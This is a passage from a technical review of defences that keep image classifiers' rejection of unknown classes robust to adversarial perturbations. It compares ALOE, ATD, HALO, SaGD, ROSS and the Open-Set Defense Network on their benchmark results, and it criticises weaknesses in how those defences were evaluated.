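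A network could practise on such cases if the engineer also perturbed the images that belong in the reject class. With $u$ for an image from outside the known classes, the quantity that adversarial training minimises gains a second term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,u+\delta,r)\Big]$$

This term penalises the network whenever a perturbation gets an outside image accepted. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) explores the related idea of adding a small number of perturbed out-of-distribution images to adversarial training, because existing defences, including adversarial training, performed much worse when the attacker started from an out-of-distribution image.

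## Does adversarial training protect the rejection of unknown classes?

Standard adversarial training perturbs images of known classes and teaches the network to keep their labels. This gives some protection against false novelty attacks. The usual loss for a known image is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct class. If training brings this loss down to $\ell$ or less for every perturbation within the budget, then

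$$S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x+\delta)\;\ge\;p_y(x+\delta)\;\ge\;e^{-\ell}$$

With a worst-case loss of 0.22, the network's confidence stays at 0.80 or higher wherever the attacker moves the image, so the network will accept the image at any threshold below 0.80. The loss sets no such lower limit on the maximum logit, because subtracting 4 from every logit lowers the maximum by 4 but leaves the loss unchanged.

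If a network is adversarially trained only on cats and dogs, its training includes no perturbed foxes. Its predictions can therefore be stable around every cat and dog image, while a small perturbation to a fox image can still make it confidently predict one of the known classes.

*HALO*, a 2025 paper on robust out-of-distribution detection, demonstrates the problem using points in a plane. Two squares, each 3 units wide, contain the known classes. Two more contain outliers, which here means training examples from outside the known classes. The attacker can move any point by up to 1.5 units along each axis. The paper trained four copies of a small network on clean points from all the squares, teaching them to split probability evenly for outliers. The first copy had no adversarial training. The second also trained on perturbed known points, the third on perturbed outliers, and the fourth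 on both.

The squares are far enough apart that a network can handle every perturbed point correctly, but only the copy trained on both kinds of perturbation did. The copy trained only on perturbed known points labelled all such points correctly but accepted some perturbed outliers as known.

One known square has its left edge at 0, and the nearest outlier square has its right edge at −4. Attacks can move points by up to 1.5, so known points can reach −1.5 and outliers can reach −2.5. A border at −3 would put every clean point and every perturbed known point on the correct side, so training on perturbed known points need not move the border. An attacker could still push an outlier from −4 to −2.5 and get it accepted. The experiment also trains the network on clean outliers, which standard adversarial training doesn't include.

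Classes in real images are less cleanly separated than the squares. An unknown class may share fur, wheels or wings with a known one, and the stability that the network learned for those features may carry over to the unknown class, though how much has to be measured.

### Attacks on the confidence of robust networks

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that enough carries over to make a separate defence of confidence unnecessary. Their theoretical argument considers two classes. Let $z$ be the true probability of one class for a given image, and let $\beta$ be the amount by which an attacker can shift the network's probability. The output that minimises the adversarial training loss is then

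$$\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1)$$

For $z=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$, this gives 0.74. An adversarially trained network is therefore less confident than an ordinary one, so an attacker who wants high confidence must raise it by more.

The argument is weak evidence that adversarial training protects the rejection of unknown classes, because it applies only to images from the training distribution. If a classifier is trained on cats and dogs, a fox has no true probability of being either. Lower confidence on known images also forces the operator to lower the threshold to avoid rejecting too many of them. An attacker then needs a smaller increase in confidence to get an unknown image accepted.

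Ledda and colleagues tested adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. They scored each image by the entropy of its softmax probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is 0 when the classifier is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. The open-set test mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 images from ten visually similar classes of CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes. They perturbed only the unknown images, using 150 steps of PGD.

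Ledda and colleagues describe the set-up of this attack as making the networks more confident on unknown images, which is a false familiarity attack, but in the caption of the results table they call it an under-confidence attack, which would do the reverse. The caption must be wrong, because lowering confidence on unknown images would have raised the AUROC, and the AUROC fell for all six networks they tested.

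One network, which RobustBench lists under the name Xu, fared much worse than the other five.

| | Five networks | Xu's network |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set accuracy, no attack | 88.7–93.3% | 93.7% |
| Closed-set accuracy under attack | 66.1–70.7% | 63.9% |
| AUROC on similar classes, no attack | 0.816–0.836 | 0.840 |
| AUROC on similar classes, budget 4/255 | 0.741–0.767 | 0.587 |
| AUROC on similar classes, budget 8/255 | 0.642–0.676 | 0.348 |
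| AUROC on handwritten digits, no attack | 0.602–0.777 | 0.943 |
| AUROC on handwritten digits, budget 8/255 | 0.541–0.745 | 0.914 |

Ledda and colleagues regard these results as a clear sign of robustness, because small perturbations can completely defeat an undefended network. This is reasonable for the five networks, although the attack still raised the share of unknown images they accepted from 51–60% to 69–78%, at thresholds that accepted 95% of known images. For Xu's network, the share rose from 70% to 100%. The attack did not alter the known images, so the thresholds were set on clean images, as an operator would set them.

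This failure was hard to predict from the closed-set accuracy of Xu's network or its excellent results on handwritten digits. The network's large uncertainty span was a better warning sign. Ledda and colleagues use this term for the gap between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can give an image. On known images, the span averaged 0.92 for Xu's network and between 0.35 and 0.56 for the others. An engineer can measure it without any unknown images, but six networks are too few to show how reliable a warning it is.

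### What adversarial training costs, and what outliers add

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Vaze and colleagues found that better classifiers generally reject unknown classes better, so this loss of accuracy could also make a model worse at rejecting them, even without an attack. Lower confidence on known images would have the same effect, because it would bring their scores closer to those of unknown images.

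In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) trained the same architecture in several ways and compared how well each version detected unfamiliar images. They used the maximum softmax probability as the score and averaged the AUROC over six sets of unfamiliar images, such as house numbers, textures and scenes. Their attack perturbed the known images to look unfamiliar and the unfamiliar ones to look known, with a budget of only 1/255.

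| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.916 | 0.103 | 0.719 | 0.024 |
| Perturbed known images | 0.872 | 0.667 | 0.718 | 0.413 |
| Perturbed known images, clean outliers | 0.978 | 0.784 | 0.846 | 0.538 |
| Perturbed known images, perturbed outliers | 0.983 | 0.913 | 0.837 | 0.612 |

Training on perturbed images of known classes lowered unattacked AUROC by 0.044 on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on CIFAR-100. On German traffic signs, AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.985 for ordinary training. These reductions are modest, but so is the allowed perturbation size, and larger perturbations are generally harder for a network to learn to resist.

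Training on clean outliers, known as outlier exposure, more than recovered the loss. It trains the network to divide its probability evenly among the known classes when the input is an outlier. Without adversarial training, outlier exposure did not resist attack. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.985 on clean tests to 0.251 under attack.

The last row of the table is Chen and colleagues' own defence, ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure). It minimises

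$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_U(u+\delta)\Big]$$

where $u$ is an outlier, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and

$$L_U(u)=-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(u)$$

is the cross-entropy between an even split over the $K$ known classes and the network's output. With ten classes, $L_U$ is 2.30 for an even split and 4.15 if the network gives one class 91% and the others 1% each. The first term is ordinary adversarial training, and the second is the added term for perturbed outside images, with an even split as the target instead of a reject class.

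Earlier methods perturbed outliers but not known images. ACET, from 2019, did this with the same even-split target, and ATOM with a reject class. The plane experiment suggests that such training would leave a network open to false novelty attacks. *HALO* confirms this for ATOM, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unknown ones. At a budget of 8/255, ATOM's AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.498 under false familiarity attacks and to 0.033 under false novelty attacks.

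### The 2022 re-test

ALOE's figures come from attacks that change each pixel value by at most 1/255. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argued that this limit was too small because images still look the same to a person at 8/255. They also objected that some earlier tests had attacked the classifier's label and then checked whether the detector still worked. In their own end-to-end attack, PGD followed the gradient of the detection score.

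They trained each defence for a budget of 8/255 and attacked it at 8/255 and 4/255. They used CIFAR-10 as the known classes and averaged the AUROC over eight other datasets. The table gives the best-performing score for each defence. "Feature denoising" is the network that Shao and colleagues built to resist noise, and HAT is a version of adversarial training that loses less clean accuracy.

| Defence | No attack | Unknown images attacked, 4/255 | Unknown images attacked, 8/255 | Known images attacked, 8/255 | Both attacked, 8/255 |
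|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | 0.951 | 0.493 | 0.446 | 0.427 | 0.025 |
| Adversarial training | 0.805 | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.468 | 0.208 |
| HAT | 0.821 | 0.741 | 0.648 | 0.613 | 0.415 |
| Feature denoising | 0.827 | 0.699 | 0.554 | 0.544 | 0.251 |
| ALOE | 0.843 | 0.612 | 0.538 | 0.664 | 0.287 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that almost all earlier defences do worse than random guessing. This holds when the attacker perturbs both kinds of image (last column, where every value is below 0.5), but not when the attacker perturbs only one. They also note that attacking one kind is more realistic, because attacking both effectively doubles the budget.

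Even alone, a false familiarity attack at 8/255 left ALOE at 0.538, barely above chance. HAT did better, at 0.648, although it saw no outliers in training, so perturbing outliers in training did not guarantee better protection for unknown images. ALOE's score fell from the 0.913 that Chen and colleagues reported to 0.287, but the test images also changed, so the larger budget may not account for the whole drop.

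### ATD and HALO

Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed their own defence, ATD, short for adversarially trained discriminator. It separates detection from classification. A network trained with HAT turns each image into a feature vector $h$, and a second network, the discriminator $D$, judges from the features whether the image is known (1) or not (0). A generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into artificial feature vectors that are meant to pass as known. Training solves

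$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_x\log\min_{\delta}D\big(h(x+\delta)\big)+a\,\mathbb{E}_u\log\Big(1-\max_{\delta}D\big(h(u+\delta)\big)\Big)+(1-a)\,\mathbb{E}_z\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)$$

with $a=0.5$. The discriminator has to accept known images that an attacker has made to look unfamiliar, and to reject outliers that an attacker has made to look known. It must also reject the generator's output, which gives it more varied practice than one collection of outliers can. Azizmalayeri and colleagues don't perturb the generated features, because the generator already designs them to deceive the discriminator.

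In the re-test, ATD's AUROC was 0.943 without an attack, 0.862 when the attacker perturbed the unknown images and 0.837 when the attacker perturbed the known ones. The attack used 100 PGD steps against ATD and only 10 against the older defences, but more steps made little difference to the older defences that Azizmalayeri and colleagues checked. Attacking the classifier's label instead of the detection score lowered ATD's AUROC only to 0.918, which confirms that a test that attacks labels can greatly understate how vulnerable rejection is.

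Much of ATD's resistance comes from its features. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced the HAT network with an ordinary one, the AUROC under a false familiarity attack fell from 0.862 to 0.147. When they kept the HAT features but trained the discriminator on clean examples, the AUROC was 0.720. The HAT network had trained only on perturbed known images, so some of its stability evidently carries over to other images.

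HALO, the defence that gives its paper its name, goes back to a single classifier. ALOE asks the network to learn the right answer from perturbed images only. HALO separates the right answer on clean images from the stability of that answer, an idea it takes from a form of adversarial training called TRADES. For a known image and an outlier, the losses are

$$\ell_{\text{known}}=-\log p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),p(x+\delta)\big)+\gamma\,\ell_{\text{helper}}$$

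$$\ell_{\text{outlier}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(u),U\big)+\beta\max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(u),p(u+\delta)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ, and $U$ gives every class the same probability. Training minimises the average of the first loss plus $\eta$ times the average of the second. An engineer can raise $\beta$ to make the model more stable, though this lowers its performance on clean inputs, or use a different $\beta$ in each loss to defend more strongly against one direction of attack.

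The helper term comes from HAT. Adversarial training tends to push the border of a class further out than the perturbation budget requires, which lowers accuracy on clean inputs. HAT therefore trains the robust network to give $x+2\delta$ the label that an ordinary network gives $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a perturbation. This makes the robust network less likely to keep the original label far beyond the budget.

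Adding outliers raises AUROC much more than adding the helper term. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, TRADES had an average AUROC of 0.719 over six datasets. Adding outliers raised it to 0.902, and adding the helper term as well raised it to 0.920. Under a false familiarity attack at 8/255, the three averages were 0.608, 0.779 and 0.802.

The paper supports these figures with several checks. Increasing the attack from 40 to 120 steps hardly changed the result, and attacks that did not use HALO's gradients were weaker. However, the attack on unknown images raises $L_U$, an imperfect measure of how familiar an image looks. If the network is far from confident and gives nine classes 11% each and the tenth class one part in a billion, $L_U$ is 4.05, nearly as high as the 4.15 for an output with 91% on one class. PGD may therefore use part of its budget to rule out classes without making the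 image look more familiar. A stronger test would raise each known class's probability in turn and keep the best result, which might lower the AUROC somewhat.

### Distant outliers and similar unknown classes

The averages combine tests of very different difficulty. It is much easier to tell a photograph of a cat from a handwritten digit or a close-up of fabric than from a photograph of a leopard, and open-set recognition is mostly concerned with cases like the leopard. Using CIFAR-10 as the unknown classes for CIFAR-100, or the reverse, gives a harder test because the two datasets have different classes but the same style of image.

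ATD's average AUROC of 0.862 under false familiarity attacks excludes the tests that use one CIFAR dataset as the known classes and the other as the unknown classes, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues report separately. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, ATD's AUROC was 0.977 for attacked handwritten digits and 0.641 for attacked CIFAR-100 images. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, its AUROC was 0.959 for attacked digits and 0.322 for attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with only 0.575 for CIFAR-10 images before the attack.

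*HALO* compares the defences under one training procedure. The table gives the AUROC before and after a false familiarity attack at 8/255.

| Known classes | Unknown images | TRADES | ALOE | ATD | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.737 → 0.630 | 0.766 → 0.589 | 0.899 → 0.729 | 0.961 → 0.874 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.717 → 0.586 | 0.738 → 0.537 | 0.801 → 0.605 | 0.834 → 0.675 |
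| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.594 → 0.442 | 0.632 → 0.444 | 0.689 → 0.489 | 0.799 → 0.567 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.653 → 0.481 | 0.642 → 0.434 | 0.565 → 0.387 | 0.682 → 0.430 |

TRADES trains only on known classes, while the other three methods also use outliers. Training on perturbed outliers, as HALO does, helps most when the unknown images are least like the known ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, HALO outperforms TRADES under attack by 0.244 on textures and by 0.089 on CIFAR-100 images. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, HALO outperforms TRADES by 0.125 on textures but does worse by 0.050 on CIFAR-10 images.

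Where HALO does better on similar classes, the outliers have raised its AUROC before the attack. They did not reduce the drop under attack, which was 0.159 for CIFAR-100 images, compared with 0.131 for TRADES.

Adversarial training also worsens detection when there is no attack. HALO had an AUROC of 0.834 for clean CIFAR-100 images, compared with 0.906 for a network trained on the same outliers without perturbations. Under a false familiarity attack, however, the AUROC of the network trained without perturbations fell to 0.002.

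The number of classes explains only part of CIFAR-100's difficulty. When HALO trained on 25 of the 100 classes, its AUROC for attacked CIFAR-10 images rose only from 0.430 to 0.506. In a test with German traffic signs as the known classes and textures as the unknown images, HALO's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.983. The paper presents this test as close to autonomous driving, but textures are a poor substitute for road signs that were absent from training.

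### Do the training outliers resemble the test?

All three defences train on images from outside the known classes. The standard open-set test forbids this because nobody can collect examples of something that has yet to appear, such as a new malware strain. If the training outliers resemble the unfamiliar images in the test, a good result may show only that the network recognises images like those it was trained on. Azizmalayeri and colleagues make this criticism of ALOE, which they expect to work only when its training outliers are close to the unfamiliar images it is later given.

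There are reasons for concern in all three papers:

- ALOE's outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge and varied collection from the web. Chen and colleagues removed the images that also appear in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but such a broad collection may well contain scenes and objects like those in the test datasets.
- ATD trains on photographs of food, which are unlike most of its test images. But Azizmalayeri and colleagues chose the best discriminator by its performance on photographs of house numbers, which may have helped it to reject handwritten digits.
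- HALO's outliers come from TIN597, a companion set to TinyImageNet, and TinyImageNet is one of the test datasets. The two have no images in common, but a network that trained on clean TIN597 images rejected clean TinyImageNet images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9997.

Resemblance between the training outliers and the unknown test images cannot fully explain HALO's advantage over TRADES under attack. If it did, the advantage should be largest on TinyImageNet, but it was 0.126 there, compared with 0.150 for house numbers and 0.244 for textures. The network seems to have learned something general from the outliers about images that are far from the known classes.

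Engineers building a real system can also collect outside images, regardless of a benchmark's rules. It is still unclear whether training on those images protects the rejection of a new class that resembles a known one. A direct test would withhold some classes from a dataset, train on outliers that look like neither the known nor the withheld classes, and then attack images of the withheld classes. The tests of ALOE, ATD and HALO instead use whole other datasets as the unfamiliar images. The two CIFAR pairings come closest to the direct test, and they give the weakest results.

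### Newer defences without outliers

The 2025 paper *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* argues against relying on large outlier sets, and its system, SaGD, trains only on perturbed images of the known classes. SaGD tries to confine each known class to a small region of the network's features, so that other images tend to fall outside. One part of the training loss pulls the images of a class towards a central point on a sphere, and another pushes the central points of different classes apart. A second set of features, in a negatively curved space, captures hierarchies among the classes.

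SaGD generates its training perturbations with an attack called Jitter. Jitter rescales the logits before the softmax, so that a network can't weaken the attack by keeping its logits small, and adds random noise to the output to make the perturbations more varied. Perturbed images make the training loss change abruptly when the network's parameters change slightly, so SaGD looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. This is what "sharpness-aware" refers to.

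Compared with ATD, SaGD raised the average AUROC by 7.47 percentage points with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and by 10.18 with CIFAR-100. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the share of unknown images it accepted was also lower, by 14.91 and 17.71 points respectively. This is good evidence that a method can achieve competitive results without outliers. But the averages cover five different attacks and one condition without an attack, so, like Kallis's averages, they can understate the risk from the strongest attack. SaGD's loss also has no term for perturbed unknown images, so its protection against attacks that make unknown images look known depends on the compact classes having enough space around them.

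ROSS, which *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* introduced in May 2026, needs neither outliers nor retraining. It adds random noise to an input many times, computes an existing familiarity score for each noisy copy and takes the median $m$. A perturbation that works only at one precise point should lose much of its effect on the median. ROSS also measures how much the scores vary, using their median absolute deviation $\sigma$, on the theory that scores are less stable for unfamiliar inputs. The final score is

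$$S_{\mathrm{ROSS}}=\min(t,m)+\max(0,m-t)\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $t$ is the 5th percentile of $m$ on known images and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for stability. Suppose $t=6$ and $\lambda=1$. An input with a median of 8 scores 12 if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 9 if $\sigma$ is 2. An input with a median of 5 scores 5 however stable it is.

The paper reports strong results against attacks in both directions, with gains over earlier methods of up to 40 AUROC points. It contrasts this with PRO and ODIN, which each resist attacks in one direction better than in the other. The paper describes its method's resistance as empirical, and its evidence is the AUROC under PGD attacks. It does not prove a bound on how far a perturbation within the budget could move the score.

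The paper also attributes ROSS's resistance to its computing the median and the deviation without gradients. This is weak protection by itself, since an attacker with access to the network can compute a gradient for each noisy copy and average them. Stronger noise improves resistance but lowers performance on clean images.

The formula applies the stability bonus only to inputs whose median is above $t$, so the bonus can't move any input across $t$. An operator who sets the threshold at $t$ to accept 95% of known images would make the same decisions with the median alone. The bonus can raise the AUROC by reordering inputs above $t$, but it can change which inputs the system accepts only if the operator chooses a stricter threshold.

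## Can a network learn features that resist noise and still reveal unknown classes?

Several defences that train on perturbed images also need outliers to learn what to reject. In 2020, Shao and colleagues instead designed the Open-Set Defense Network to train only on known classes and to improve the features it uses to classify. They also named the problem open-set adversarial defence, which means detecting unknown classes and labelling known ones correctly when both are under attack.

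These aims can conflict. Features that resist noise must stay nearly the same when an image changes slightly, but to reveal an unknown class they must also capture details that no known class has, some of which are small. If the features leave out too much, the classifier will not be able to distinguish a fox from a dog.

### How the network works

The network begins with an encoder that turns an image into 512 numbers. The encoder is a ResNet-18, a standard image network with four main blocks. Shao and colleagues added a denoising layer after each block. Each block outputs a grid, and each position in the grid holds a list of activations describing one part of the image. Adversarial noise barely visible in the pixels can cause strong activations at positions with nothing of interest.

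The denoising layer replaces the activations $m_i$ at each position with a weighted average over the grid:

$$g_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,m_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}},\qquad w_{ij}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(m_i)\cdot\beta(m_j)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of position $j$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are transformations that the network learns, and $d$ is the number of channels. The method is called non-local means because similar positions get large weights even if they are far apart. Suppose noise has raised an activation from 2 to 5, and three similar positions have activations of 2, 2 and 3. If the noisy position gets a weight of 0.4 and the others get 0.2 each, the weighted average is 3.4, which removes more than half of the noise.

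Averaging shrinks noise, but it also shrinks genuine details that appear only once in an image, such as a marking that might reveal an unknown class. Shao and colleagues therefore gave the encoder two more tasks to make it keep more information.

One approach is to add a decoder that tries to reproduce the clean image from the 512 numbers the network computes for a perturbed version. A classifier that only has to separate trucks from dogs could rely on wheels alone, but the decoder also needs shapes and colours.

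The other task is to recognise rotations. The engineer rotates a training image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and perturbs it to hide the rotation. A small classifier then has to identify the angle, which forces the encoder to represent the object's structure. The task probably suits photographs better than digits, since a 0 or an 8 looks much the same upside down.

Training minimises the sum of three losses, with equal weight on each:

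$$\mathcal L=-\log p_y(x^{\mathrm{adv}})+\big\|x-G(F(x^{\mathrm{adv}}))\big\|^2-\log q_r(x_r^{\mathrm{adv}})$$

Here $F$ is the encoder, $G$ is the decoder, and $q_r$ is the probability that the rotation classifier assigns to the correct rotation $r$ of the rotated, perturbed image $x_r^{\mathrm{adv}}$. The first term is the ordinary adversarial training loss. At test time, the image goes through only the encoder and the main classifier, and OpenMax then accepts or rejects it.

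### Learning from a second network

Shao, Perera and colleagues (2022) made two changes in *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning*, one of which was to replace the averaging layers with filters that reduce activations selectively. One filter gives each channel a weight between 0 and 1, and another does the same for each position. An activation in a channel with weight 0.2, at a position with weight 0.5, keeps a tenth of its value. The first filter weights channels separately because noise affects some of them much more than others.

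They also added a peer, an ordinary ResNet-18 that trains on the clean version of each image. The two networks learn to match each other's probabilities. Writing $p$ for the main network's output and $\tilde p$ for the peer's, the main network's loss gains the term

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p(x),\,p(x^{\mathrm{adv}})\big)$$

and the peer minimises its own classification loss plus the same divergence with the two outputs exchanged. Suppose the peer gives a clean photograph of a cat 80% for "cat", 15% for "dog" and 5% for "truck". The label alone would teach the main network only that the image is a cat. The peer also teaches it that cats resemble dogs more than trucks, and that should help OpenMax, which checks whether all the logits fit the usual pattern.

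Shao and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, in which one network trains on both clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC under PGD was 0.561, compared with 0.744 for the version with a peer. This does not show that clean and perturbed images need separate networks, because HALO trains one network on both, with a loss that keeps the outputs for the two versions of an image close together.

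### The tests and their results

Shao and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet into known and unknown classes in the usual proportions. They split SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, into six known digits and four unknown ones. They perturbed both known and unknown test images and averaged the results over three random splits of each dataset.

On CIFAR-10, FGSM lowered the closed-set accuracy of an undefended network from 93.1% to 31.8%. The 2020 network reached 88.2% under the same attack, with a spread of 3.0 points over the splits. (The 2020 paper's introduction gives the unattacked accuracy as 96.0%, but that is the figure for SVHN.) Under PGD, accuracy was 13.0% without a defence, 74.2% with the 2020 network and 76.3% with the 2022 network.

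The next table gives the AUROC for rejecting unknown classes, with the spread over the three splits. Every method used OpenMax. "Denoising layers" means adversarial training with the averaging layers but without the decoder or the rotation task.

| | SVHN, FGSM | SVHN, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | TinyImageNet, FGSM | TinyImageNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.564 ± 0.013 | 0.541 ± 0.029 | 0.515 ± 0.028 | 0.456 ± 0.006 | 0.480 ± 0.028 | 0.486 ± 0.013 |
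| Adversarial training | 0.614 ± 0.081 | 0.653 ± 0.041 | 0.753 ± 0.012 | 0.688 ± 0.032 | 0.651 ± 0.082 | 0.566 ± 0.010 |
| Denoising layers | 0.646 ± 0.147 | 0.649 ± 0.043 | 0.769 ± 0.037 | 0.698 ± 0.025 | 0.653 ± 0.052 | 0.561 ± 0.016 |
| 2020 network | 0.714 ± 0.042 | 0.716 ± 0.027 | 0.791 ± 0.011 | 0.707 ± 0.018 | 0.708 ± 0.051 | 0.583 ± 0.019 |
| 2022 network | 0.794 ± 0.028 | 0.745 ± 0.028 | 0.821 ± 0.009 | 0.744 ± 0.021 | 0.768 ± 0.051 | 0.599 ± 0.008 |

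Without an attack, the undefended network had an AUROC of 0.913 on SVHN, 0.812 on CIFAR-10 and 0.595 on TinyImageNet. Neither paper reports how the defended networks perform on clean images, so we don't know whether the defence reduces performance when there is no attack, or by how much.

The 2020 network's clearest gain was on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, it was only 0.008 ahead of the denoising layers alone, less than the spread of either method's results across splits. Part of that spread arises because some splits are harder for every method, so the small lead could still be consistent, but three splits are too few to be confident that it is.

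TinyImageNet is a poor test of the defence, because a defence that beats the undefended network's 0.595 while under attack has beaten a weak classifier. That score was barely above the old baseline of 0.577, which Vaze and colleagues later raised to 0.827 just by training the classifier better.

The 2022 paper added three tests. In the black-box test, the attacker computes perturbations on an adversarially trained substitute network with a different architecture. In the occlusion test, the attacker inserts a small rectangle with a carefully chosen pattern to simulate stickers on road signs or patterned glasses. The third test used ImageNet, with 100 known classes and 900 unknown ones. The table gives AUROCs.

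| Test | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Adversarial training | 2020 network | 2022 network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, black-box FGSM | 0.913 | 0.528 | 0.767 | 0.800 | 0.803 |
| SVHN, black-box PGD | 0.913 | 0.531 | 0.695 | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-10, black-box FGSM | 0.800 | 0.513 | 0.705 | 0.736 | 0.749 |
| CIFAR-10, black-box PGD | 0.800 | 0.528 | 0.726 | 0.767 | 0.768 |
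| CIFAR-10, occlusion | 0.812 | 0.541 | 0.764 | 0.795 | 0.799 |
| TinyImageNet, occlusion | 0.595 | 0.503 | 0.645 | 0.656 | 0.674 |
| ImageNet, white-box FGSM | 0.685 | 0.487 | 0.609 | – | 0.721 |
| ImageNet, white-box PGD | 0.685 | 0.498 | 0.541 | – | 0.570 |

The 2022 network's results in the black-box and occlusion tests had a spread of between 0.005 and 0.036, so most of its leads over the 2020 network are too small to mean much. The ImageNet results were reported without a spread. On ImageNet, the 2022 network's closed-set accuracy under PGD was 38.4%, compared with 33.3% for adversarial training and 0.4% for the undefended network.

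Shao and colleagues also ran an experiment with a fixed rejection threshold, and the results were much worse. All ten CIFAR-10 classes were known, and the unknowns were photographs from ImageNet and LSUN (a collection of scenes). They measured the F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, averaged over the classes. The undefended network scored between 76 and 82 out of 100 on clean images and between 4 and 7 under PGD. Under the same attack, the 2020 network scored between 44 and 47, and the 2022 network between 58 and 67. An operator would notice a loss of that size, which the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 do not suggest.

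### How much does each part add?

Shao and colleagues removed parts of the network in turn and attacked the remaining network with PGD on CIFAR-10. Every defended network in the table uses adversarial training. The right-hand column shows the newer denoising layers.

| Parts | AUROC, 2020 paper | AUROC, 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial training alone | 0.661 | 0.661 |
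| With decoder | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| With denoising layers | 0.685 | 0.699 |
| With denoising layers and decoder | 0.682 | 0.705 |
| With decoder and rotation task | 0.685 | 0.670 |
| With all three | 0.696 | 0.717 |
| With all three and the peer network | – | 0.737 |

Adversarial training raised the AUROC by 0.20. The other components together added 0.035 in the 2020 network and 0.076 in the 2022 network, so the parts distinctive to this defence provide a small share of its resistance.

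It is hard to tell how much any single part contributes. Both papers test the decoder and rotation task together without denoising layers, with an AUROC of 0.685 in one and 0.670 in the other. If the training was otherwise the same, repeating a run can change the result by about as much as adding a part does. The AUROC without an attack was 0.837 in the ablation and 0.812 on average over the three splits, which suggests that the ablation used a single split.

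### The attack aimed at the label

The main weakness of these tests is that the attacks on unknown images are not designed to make them look more familiar. For a known image, Shao and colleagues computed the perturbation that raises the loss for the correct label. An unknown image has no correct label among the known classes, so they used the label the network predicted, and the attack tries to change that prediction.

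Suppose an image of a fox produces logits of 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "truck", and the system rejects images whose largest logit is below 6. An attack on the predicted label lowers "cat" and raises "dog". Partway through, the logits might be 4, 4.5 and 1. The label has changed, but the largest logit has fallen from 5 to 4.5, so the fox looks less familiar and the attack has helped the defender. A stronger attack might continue until "dog" reached 8, and the system would accept the fox. A false familiarity attack would raise the "cat" logit from 5 to at least 6.

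A network trained to resist perturbations is more likely to stop the attack partway. The test can therefore make a defence look better than it is, because some unknown images that the attacker failed to push far enough will have become easier to reject.

The results for undefended networks also suggest that the test was weak. On ImageNet, PGD left the undefended network with almost no correct labels but an AUROC of 0.498, which means that its ranking of known and unknown images was close to random. An attack on the rejection score reverses the ranking. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024), with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unknown ones, such an attack lowered the AUROC of an undefended network with OpenMax from 0.864 to 0.000. It lowered the AUROC of an adversarially trained network with OpenMax from 0.824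 to 0.278.

In their 2022 re-test, Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked a version of Shao and colleagues' defence with the newer denoising layers, targeting either the label or the detection score. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the attack on the label lowered the AUROC only from 0.827 to 0.813, but cut closed-set accuracy to 41.9%. The attack on the detection score lowered the AUROC to 0.544 and left accuracy at 77.7%.

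Shao and colleagues ran PGD for only five steps, but the number of steps probably mattered less than the attack's target, since Azizmalayeri and colleagues gained little from running more than ten. The original perturbation budget was not especially small either. Five steps of 0.01 can change a pixel value by up to 0.05, which is about 13 levels out of 255 if values run from 0 to 1.

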